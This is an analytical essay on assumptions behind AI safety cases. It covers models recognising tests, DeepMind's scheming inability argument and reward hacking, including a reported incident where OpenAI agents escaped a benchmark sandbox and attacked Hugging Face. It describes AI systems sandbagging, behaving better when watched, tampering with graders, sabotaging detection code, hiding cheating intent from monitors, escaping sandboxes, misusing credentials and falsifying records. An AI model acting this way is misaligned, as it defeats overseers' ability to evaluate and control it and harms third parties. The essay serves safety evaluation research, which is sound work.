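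Safety arguments now rely on the claim that a model can't significantly help anyone make a novel weapon, as they relied on the claim about novices in early 2025. Anthropic's 2025 tests already showed one way this newer claim could become false without anyone noticing. For one test of unusual biological problem-solving with no clear danger level, Anthropic treated a score similar to the previous model's as only weak evidence that the new model was safe. It was concerned about a "frog-boiling effect," in which models that each improve only slightly on the last can pass a threshold even though every comparison looks reassuring.

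## The claim that models do not know when they are being tested

Anthropic's worry about small steps between models concerned how to interpret test scores. Those scores also depend on a more basic assumption, that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, calls this a "silent assumption" of safety benchmarks. It is easiest to justify if models can't tell tests from real use, but by mid-2025 researchers had good evidence that the leading models could.

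Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, together with its ability to use that knowledge. Evaluation awareness is one part of this, a model's recognition that it is being tested and not used for real. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) distinguishes between a model's ability to tell the two apart and its propensity to consider the question unprompted and act on the answer, which a model with the ability may rarely do.

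### Why other safety claims depend on it

The argument from test results to real use is short:

1. The model behaved acceptably in tests.
2. The model can't tell tests from real use.
3. So the model will behave about as well in real use.

Developers rely on step 2 even when their claim is about something else. A developer may report that a model failed at cyberattacks, refused to help with weapons, or did not interfere with surrounding systems. All three reports describe behaviour in tests, and a model that recognised the tests might underperform in the first and behave unusually well in the other two. The three claims can therefore weaken at the same time even though each has its own tests. The two identical guidance units on Ariane 5 similarly shut down together because they shared a false assumption.

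Demonstrated abilities are less in doubt when a model may know it is being tested, but they still need some checking because the model may use that knowledge to cheat, as Li and colleagues note.

Step 2 is stronger than the argument strictly needs. The argument would also hold if the model recognised every test but behaved no differently. The developer would then have to show that recognising a test doesn't change the model's behaviour, rather than that the model can't recognise one.

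### What recognition does to the arithmetic

Suppose a developer tests a model 3,000 times for some harmful action, and the model never takes it. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/*n*, or 0.1% for 3,000 tests.

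If the model recognises a share *r* of the tests and always behaves well when it does, those tests will find no bad behaviour, however badly the model behaves in real use. Only the other *n*(1 − *r*) tests are informative about real use, so the bound becomes 3/(*n*(1 − *r*)).

| Share of 3,000 tests recognised | Tests that carry information | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.1% |
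| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | about 10% |

If the model recognizes 90% of tests, the developer would need to run 30,000 to get back to a bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. Over a million uses, a failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures and a rate of 1% means 10,000.

The 0.1% figure depends on the tests being independent and a fair sample of the situations the model will meet, on graders noticing every failure, and on recognition having no effect. The 1% figure keeps the first three assumptions but replaces the last with the assumption that the model behaves perfectly in every test it recognises. It also depends on the optimistic assumption that the tests the model fails to recognise are typical of the rest. If tests of the most harmful actions are the easiest to spot, the 300 unrecognised tests may hardly cover those actions, and the 1% bound doesn't apply to them.

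The 1% bound would be too pessimistic if the model mistook some real use for a test and behaved well there too. The developer also has to know *r* to use the formula.

### How researchers found that models can tell

The early evidence was anecdotal. Li and colleagues recall that in 2024, during a test of finding information in a text, Claude 3 Opus speculated that someone had inserted the information as a joke or to check its attention. The same year, Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which covers seven components of situational awareness. In one of its categories, a model must judge whether a short excerpt comes from a test or from real use.

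Needham and colleagues built a benchmark for that question in 2025, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and tested nine frontier models on it. They scored the models by AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that the best model scored below a simple human baseline. That is a fair qualification, but models that recognize tests less well than people do can still make test results unreliable.

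Li and colleagues at LASR Labs and AISI repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each model family from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest. Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being tested (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

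These scores depend a good deal on method. Questions that worked well on one model could understate another's ability by up to 0.08. Changing which model produced the real-use transcripts also shifted the results enough to change which model ranked higher. In one comparison, models wrongly answered "test" for about half of the real-use transcripts.

Li and colleagues asked the model directly whether it was being tested, so they treat their scores as an upper bound on what it would notice unprompted. The bound holds only if the model answers honestly, which neither they nor earlier researchers have checked.

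Awareness of being tested can also grow during the training of a single model. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate at which the model mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80% over training. This awareness has already influenced the results of tests of whether models behave as intended, according to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint post by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for covert scheming. Li and colleagues cite the same post for the finding that reasoning of this kind emerged in OpenAI's o3 purely from reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. A model can therefore develop this ability without its developer intending it, and the finished model may recognize a test that an early version took at face value.

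### DeepMind's argument from inability

Google DeepMind's 2025 argument that one of its models could not do severe harm by covertly pursuing unintended goals relied on a lack of situational awareness. The model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside the company, and the argument ran as follows:

1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
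2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.
3. So it could not cause severe harm in this way.

DeepMind supported step 2 with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The stealth tests included covering up an action and getting text past an automated classifier, and DeepMind compared the model's results with those of a few people. In the awareness tests, the model worked as an agent on a Linux computer. In nine of them, it had to notice that it could not finish its task without changing a configuration file. The other two involved a broken tool and information in logs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the most demanding stealth tests and did not reliably show the behaviour that the awareness tests were meant to detect.

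Outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the argument and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They praised DeepMind for explaining its reasoning, releasing its tests and being unusually open about its doubts. But they judged that the results gave only moderate support to the narrow claim that the model lacked the skills the tests measured, and weak support to the claim that it lacked the skills that matter in real use. DeepMind counted eleven awareness tests, but nine were versions of one task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. All of the tests checked the model mostly by itself and in single sessions, whereas a deployed system may have memory, tools and a prompt with a lot of information about its surroundings.

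The reviewers also criticized Step 1, in which DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm inside a company. They cited two accidents: the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024, and the 2012 software error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. These show that one bad change can get past normal checks. They are weaker evidence about a model that wants to do harm, since nobody was trying to hide anything, but the reviewers' point is that the damage required no hiding.

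The objection most relevant to evaluation awareness is that a model may fail a test deliberately. DeepMind listed evaluation awareness and sandbagging among the reasons its results might understate the model's abilities, but argued that its case would hold in the near future. The reviewers found no argument for setting those reasons aside. A model without situational awareness will fail a test for it, but so may a model that has it and would rather its developers didn't know. Failure is therefore evidence that a model lacks situational awareness only if the developer has some other reason to dismiss the second explanation.

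It is hard to say how much that mattered for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Li and colleagues' later measurements, it was one of the two weakest models at recognising tests, but its score of 0.76 was far above chance. This is consistent with DeepMind's results, because recognising test transcripts is a different skill from getting round a limit on one's own work. But a developer could have read "lacks situational awareness" to mean that the model couldn't recognise tests, when it had some ability to do so.

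### The newest figures

By early 2026, test recognition was strong enough to stop an assessment. Apollo Research tested two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable. A forum post in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* identifies the evaluator as Apollo and the model as Opus 4.6. Apollo's refusal is consistent with a "cannot rule out" rule, which would require evaluators not to treat good behaviour in a recognised test as evidence either way.

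Anthropic's more recent system cards use a measure that looks inside the model. An investigator with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was:

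| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The same post criticises the system card for giving almost no estimate of how much recognition changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without one, a reader who learns that 43% of the transcripts are affected doesn't know whether to expect the model to behave better or worse in real use.

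OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of evaluation awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the card, adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, including when it didn't mention them. GPT-6 Astra never attacked surrounding systems in OpenAI's cyber tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, but that result is weaker evidence of safety if the model recognised the tests.

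### Does recognition change what a model does?

Much of the evidence consists of models mentioning tests in their reasoning, which can easily underestimate how often they recognize one. Li and colleagues cite a finding that models without a written chain of reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, though nothing in their behavior suggests that they are unaware of being tested.

Heidari and colleagues compared the internal states of six open-weight models with what the models wrote. In every model, a simple probe of those states could separate test prompts from real users' prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no sign that it had noticed the test. The internal signal was almost unrelated to the written one across individual prompts. That signal might partly reflect the style of the prompts rather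 than recognition of a test. But when the researchers strengthened it artificially, the models mentioned tests more often, which suggests that it is related to recognition.

Sceptics have a better objection, that recognising a test may not change how a model behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two studies from 2026. Knecht and colleagues found that models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test, acting on that and controlling it are abilities that vary independently.

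In the most detailed comparison with real use, models unexpectedly behaved worse when tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) tested whether six OpenAI models respect warnings they come across during a task, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real tasks.

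Success seemed to depend on the model's guess about the purpose of the test. Runs succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% of the time when it guessed the opposite aim, resisting malicious instructions planted in its material. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted trick has a reason to ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen then told models about the test directly. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated produced no significant change, but telling it the right or the wrong objective moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

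This result helps the sceptics less than it seems to. The test erred on the side of caution, which is the better direction, but only for this one behaviour. The result still refutes the premise that models behave the same way in tests as in real use, and the size and direction of the error depended on the model's guess about whether it was being tested. A later model that guesses better could score higher on the same test without behaving any better in real use, and the developer would record an improvement. The evidence is also limited, because Hsu and Arnesen matched tests to real tasks only approximately and studied six models from one company.

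Other experiments found that models behave better when they think someone is watching. Researchers at TCS Research and KIIT Bhubaneswar gave ten models everyday dilemmas along with a rule to follow. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that the models followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers, with a gap ranging from about 5 to 50 percentage points. Most of these models were well behind the frontier, and reading a notice about monitoring is easier than noticing a test unprompted. The experiment shows that some models adjust their behavior, but not how often they would do so in a realistic safety test.

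The newest and most tentative result comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which tested models in an environment that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 took the shortcut 57% of the time without the line and 53% with it. For Claude Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial setting, which peralice chose because it had shown the most telling change before. Still, four days earlier peralice had published a post about how models often don't stop cheating when it is obvious that they are in a test. If the new figures hold up, it was fair to say of Claude Fable 5.1 that recognising a test doesn't change behaviour, but this is wrong for Claude Fable 5.2.

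### What developers do about it

Developers have mostly stopped claiming that their models can't recognise tests. Instead, they try to make tests harder to recognise, measure how much recognition matters, and gather evidence outside of tests.

In a post of 3 December 2026, OpenAI wrote that each generation of models notices artificial settings more easily, for instance through inconsistencies in simulated tools, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look fake to the next (Infobae). Replaying real conversations doesn't fully solve this, because the simulated parts can still reveal that it is a test. Li and colleagues examined one version of the method, in which researchers delete the end of a real conversation and have the tested model write a new one. They found that the style of the model that produced the original still affected the results after nine messages were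 deleted. They recommend using real-use transcripts from the same family of models as the tested model where possible.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also try to suppress its recognition of tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. The result is encouraging, but they knew what to look for because they had created the difference themselves. Outside evaluators usually can't use this method on commercial models because they don't have the weights.

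Evidence from real use avoids the problem of artificial settings, but it requires failures to happen first. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use that Hsu and Arnesen measured. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures by a long-running model during limited internal use that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. The earlier tests may not have covered those situations, so the episode doesn't prove that the model had recognised them as tests.

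OpenAI also gives AI agents large computing budgets to search for misbehaviour in other models. These auditors found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task and models that fabricated records (Infobae). *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (РБК-Украина, 2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that the results depend on the auditors' access and resources and don't show how common the problems are in real use. Audits can therefore disprove a claim that a model never does something, but they can't provide the failure rate that a safety case needs.

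According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 on reinforcement learning advise developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set blocking thresholds, levels of recognition that would hold up the work. Developers who follow this advice would be checking a premise they used to leave unstated, that models do not know when they are being tested.

The value of such a threshold depends on what is being measured. If a developer counts only written mentions of tests, a model that recognises tests without saying so will pass. With a measure like Anthropic's, a hypothetical threshold of 40% would have passed Claude Opus 5.5 and blocked Claude Mythos 5.2, even though that result would not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse in real use. A threshold on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour would be closer to what the safety argument needs, but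 developers would have to measure this for every new model.

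## The claim that cheating on tasks is harmless

A model that notices it is being tested can use what it knows about the test to cheat. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well by exploiting the grading instead of doing what the task's designers wanted. They saw it in simple game-playing programs long before language models could recognise a test, and for years it was easy to treat as a curiosity.

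### The boat race

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. They trained a reinforcement learning agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course, not by making progress around it. Clark and Amodei assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. But the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

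The training had worked properly. As DeepMind (2020) explained in retelling the story, the reward for hitting targets made going in circles the best strategy.

Clark and Amodei described the behaviour as "harmless and amusing in the context of a video game". The mention of a video game matters, because they went on to warn that imperfect measures of what people want can lead to dangerous actions. Spelled out, the reassurance has three premises:

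1. The agent is weak. It can exploit a quirk of its task and nothing more.
2. The environment is a game, so nothing the agent does there affects anything outside.
3. The damage ends with the score. Cheating doesn't change how the agent behaves elsewhere, and it doesn't mislead anyone about anything important.

All three were true of the boat, but none is about cheating itself, so each could stop being true while people still described the behaviour in the same way.

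### Agents that know what the designers wanted

By 2025 the agents were much more capable. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got impossibly high scores on software and AI research tasks. Some changed the tests or the scoring code, and others got the answer the scorer used to check their work. METR had tried the tasks on people and AI agents beforehand to make them robust to cheating.

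Unlike the boat agent, which had no idea that its designers wanted a race, the models METR tested understood what users wanted and disavowed cheating when METR asked them about it. Clearer instructions are therefore not a dependable remedy. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes a comparison in which reward hacking occurred in 80% of cases with the original prompt and 95% with an added request to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. The increase may be due to chance, but the request clearly didn't stop the cheating.

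In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a reasoning model cheated on coding tasks during training and often wrote down its intention to do so in its chain of thought. A second model could catch much of the cheating by reading that reasoning. But when the researchers penalised the model for thoughts about cheating, it learned to leave them out and kept cheating.

Models have also become more persistent. In July 2026 OpenAI described a long-running model that spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in, so that it could upload its work to the code-sharing site GitHub. Earlier models had given up on the upload. Anyone who took this as respect for the restriction would have been relying, at least in part, on those models' inability to get round it.

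### When cheating spreads

The claim that cheating does no damage beyond the score assumes that a model that learns to cheat on one kind of task learns nothing else from it. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this assumption in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They started with a model trained only to continue text and taught it about ways to cheat on coding tests, either by training it on documents that described them or by explaining them in the prompt. One cheat was to make a program exit early in a way that the grader would count as a pass. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because these cheats worked on them.

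The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also started to misbehave in situations training had not covered. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, roughly half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear better aligned with its developers than it was. Ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts made the model behave well in conversations, so a developer who tested it only there would have thought the problem solved, but it continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent.

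The researchers then tried what they call inoculation prompting. During training, they added a line to the model's standing instructions saying that cheating on these tasks was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour came less from the cheating itself than from what the cheating meant to the model. A model that cheats may learn that it is the kind of system that does forbidden things, but it has no reason to draw that conclusion if cheating is allowed. Preventing the cheating altogether also reduced the wider misbehaviour, as did more varied safety training.

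The experiment shows that cheating can spread, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in models that people use, because the researchers taught the model the cheats and chose tasks where they would work. However, Taylor and colleagues (2025) also found that training a model on low-stakes cheating led it to cheat in new ways and sometimes to cause unrelated harm. Cheating that does no damage in itself, like the boat's, can therefore still teach a model harmful behavior.

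### A score that nobody could use

In 2016, when cheating spoiled a score, OpenAI lost one entry in an internal benchmark. Ten years later, developers and outside evaluators use scores to judge how dangerous a model is, so cheating can undermine a safety argument even if the model acts only within the test.

METR (2026) ran into this in June, when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted such runs:

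| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring how much of the work the model did. But an inability argument depends on what the model could have done, and a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success can overstate the model's ability, because finding a loophole may be much easier than doing the work. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, and the upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time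 work.

Suppose a developer considered a model dangerous at a time horizon of 100 hours. Under METR's standard method, the whole interval would lie below that limit, so the developer could claim to have ruled out the danger, which it could not do under either of the other methods. The choice of scoring method would then determine whether the model needed stronger safeguards.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That judgement is reasonable, but OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, so part of the outside evaluator's evidence came from the developer. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

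### The attack on Hugging Face

About two weeks after METR's post, agents that were trying to cheat on a test attacked another company. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

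Some of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them had used an unsanctioned message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Within hours they had a way to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper about the benchmark and believed that the scorer would also check how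 they had obtained the flag, so they began a large joint effort to fool that check.

On 11 July this effort turned into an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI reports that they ran code on dozens of the company's servers, copied a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its messaging system.

The agents gained nothing by it, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained the flag. They could have passed by submitting the one they already had.

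METR judged that the main motive was to understand the scorer. It examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer. Understanding the scorer was the primary motive for about 60 of the agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records was the primary motive for roughly 30. These figures are approximate because an AI model classified the agents and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail.

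The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. METR found between three and six agents that considered telling a person what was going on, and none that did.

The premise that the environment is a game failed here. ExploitGym is a test, as CoastRunners was, and an agent confined to it could at worst have produced a false score. The boat agent in CoastRunners had nothing else to reach, but ExploitGym was separate from the outside world only as long as the containment worked. The containment failed, although OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand. OpenAI has since made its sandboxes stricter. It also requires monitoring of the model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation, so isolation is no longer the only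 barrier.

METR concluded that the group achieved things that one agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An inability argument based on testing one agent at a time would not have accounted for what the group could do.

*When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, criticised OpenAI for relying on an assessment of the model made at the start of the test. A long-running task can create new risks as the agent gains abilities, and Alabi thinks each gain should prompt a reassessment of what the agent can do and whether the task should continue. So a safety argument's assumptions can stop being true during a single run, not only when a developer releases a new model.

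In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. Similarly, some partners in the Ariane 5 programme knew about the unprotected variables, but the reviewers who might have questioned them did not notice them. Kovacs writes in SecurityWeek that Anthropic and Meta reported incidents similar to OpenAI's during cybersecurity tests, all connected with testing by the security company Irregular.

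### The case that cheating is still mostly harmless

Most reward hacking does no harm outside the task. OpenAI describes most cases as simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website. Someone who runs a model on a small coding job mostly has to worry about getting bad code. But the harmlessness of most cases doesn't show that reward hacking is safe in general, because a developer that runs tens of thousands of agents also has to worry about the rare harmful ones.

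Cheating is still harmless if the agent can't affect anything outside the task, nobody trains a model on the results, and nobody bases an important decision on the score. The boat race met these conditions well enough. Tests of the most capable models often don't, because they give the model working tools and are run to inform decisions.

Another reply is that the July attack happened in a test without normal safeguards. OpenAI had left off the protections it uses for customers and was not running its monitors of models' reasoning. It later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the standard ChatGPT set-up can reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

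This is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from a chatbot. But OpenAI produced both estimates itself, and it used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors, so the estimates are better evidence of how well it would catch this attack than of how well it would catch a different one. Developers also have reason to keep testing models without safeguards, to find out what the models can do. And the model that got round its sandbox to upload its work to GitHub was in limited internal use, not in a test. Cheating may well be harmless while the safeguards are on, but that claim needs its own evidence, and a developer would have to check it for each new model.

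Finally, the July evidence mostly supports the view that cheating is not a sign of a hidden long-term goal. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, notes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They did put a lot of work into falsifying the records of their own actions, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked outputs. But these were small, obvious trials, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer. They did not try to disguise their reasoning, where the investigators read about their plans.

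The investigators could not be certain of this. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. Their brief also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. But the harm to Hugging Face didn't require a hidden goal. Of the 100 agents in METR's sample, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. Access to other people's computers can be useful even to an agent that only wants to pass a test.

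METR's June post was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could detect cheating and concealment, it would probably also detect something more serious, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It credited OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought, which Baker and colleagues had found can teach a model to hide its intentions. But this reassurance depends on the misbehaviour staying visible. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the July investigators called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. If that is right, a developer can't restore the claim that cheating is harmless just by reporting that it detects less cheating.

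## How a safety case can state when its assumptions stop holding

Few of the claims about AI models in the preceding sections came with a date or a stated limit. Developers and evaluators mostly learned that a claim no longer held when a new result contradicted it. Industries with long experience of safety cases have ways of finding out sooner. These methods all require someone to write the premise down where a reviewer can see it, and someone to check it again.

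### Marking assumptions in the argument

Goal structuring notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the 1990s, is a common way of drawing a safety case as a diagram. Rectangles contain goals, the claims the developer wants to establish. Parallelograms contain strategies for dividing a goal into smaller ones, and circles point to evidence such as a test report. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

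Two more kinds of node record what the argument takes for granted. An assumption node, an oval marked "A", contains a statement that the argument relies on but doesn't support. A context node, a box with rounded ends, gives the conditions under which a goal applies, such as the model version, its tools and the people who may use it. Both apply to the goal they are attached to and everything beneath it, so an engineer who changes the context can see which part of the argument to recheck. In a diagram for the Ariane guidance unit, "Ariane 4 trajectory" would have been the context for the claim that the horizontal bias stays small. Anyone who changed it to "Ariane 5 trajectory" would have had to recheck that claim.

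The notation doesn't stop a developer from putting a weak claim in an oval to avoid defending it. Barnett and Thiergart therefore want regulators to make developers publish a list of the assumptions behind their tests and justify each one. For an existing model, the list would cover which routes to harm the evaluators considered, why they chose their proxy tasks and whether elicitation was adequate. Outside experts would review the justifications, and developers could hold back anything that would alert attackers to a new method. Development would stop if the developer didn't provide an adequate list. A developer that can't justify its assumptions could still run the tests and learn from them, but couldn't use them to argue that a system is safe.

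Barnett and Thiergart think a developer may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, because there is a clear standard that testers must be better than attackers at getting dangerous behaviour out of the model. Testers can have an advantage, such as a version of the model without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. No such standard exists for a model acting on its own, since testers would have to find everything it can do, including things no person would think of. The advantage over human attackers can also expire. Barnett and Thiergart point out in their second paper that attackers who obtain the weights are on essentially the same footing as the evaluators. After a theft of weights, a developer should therefore reassess its elicitation premise as well as its security.

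*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) extends the duty to deployers. Under its proposed "validity case", the provider supplies evidence of the system's capabilities and known limits, and the deployer must show that this evidence applies in its own setting. A completed documentation checklist can't show that it does. This division would suit AI agents, because a developer's tests assume certain tools and permissions, but customers often choose these themselves.

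### Defeaters and the Assurance 2.0 trial

An assumption node records what must be true for the argument to hold. A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or unsupported, and writing one down gives the developer something specific to watch for. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for safety cases in general, developers build the positive argument, search for defeaters and try to resolve them, and then decide whether they can accept the remaining doubts.

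Defeaters can attack an argument in three places, and the claims about AI models have met all of them:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim itself is false. When o1-preview solved nearly all of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, it rebutted the claim that language models can't solve them.
- An undermining defeater attacks the quality of the evidence. METR's discovery that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on many tasks undermined the scores on those tasks.
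- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim. If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there may be perfectly real and still not show how it behaves in use.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries the method on the cyber inability template. It expands the part about novel attacks, with invented details, into a claim that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. One supporting claim is that monitoring would detect every novel attack within a day. Another is that the developer would switch the model off within a day of the safety claim becoming false, and the evidence for this is a successful test of the emergency procedure.

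Barrett and colleagues then attached defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. One was that attackers try to avoid detection, and some have exploited weaknesses for long periods before anyone noticed. Another was that a company under commercial pressure might not follow the procedure that worked in the drill. The researchers thought the doubt about detection would quite likely stand, and that the whole case would fail if it were significant. They treated it as minor only so they could continue the exercise.

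In the same fragment, the claim that an AI-enabled attack won't cause losses above $1 billion within seven days of detection rests on the premise that no novel attack has ever done so. The diagram requires a separate statement to support this inference, so a reviewer can see exactly where the argument assumes that AI-enabled attacks will resemble earlier ones.

Barrett and colleagues used a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to estimate how likely each defeater in the template was to stand. The copies played roles such as economist and policy analyst and revised their estimates over several rounds.

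| Defeater | Estimated chance that it stands |
|---|---|
| Attackers have better training data than the evaluators | 73% |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% |
| Models scheme to get past fine-tuning | 19% |

The panel gave similar answers each time, within about 4 to 7 points, but this consistency doesn't show that the answers were accurate. On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, its probabilities were better calibrated than those of the forecasting site Metaculus. That is somewhat reassuring, but 50 copies of one model have the same blind spots, and accuracy on general forecasting questions is only a loose guide to how well the panel can predict a company's behavior in an emergency.

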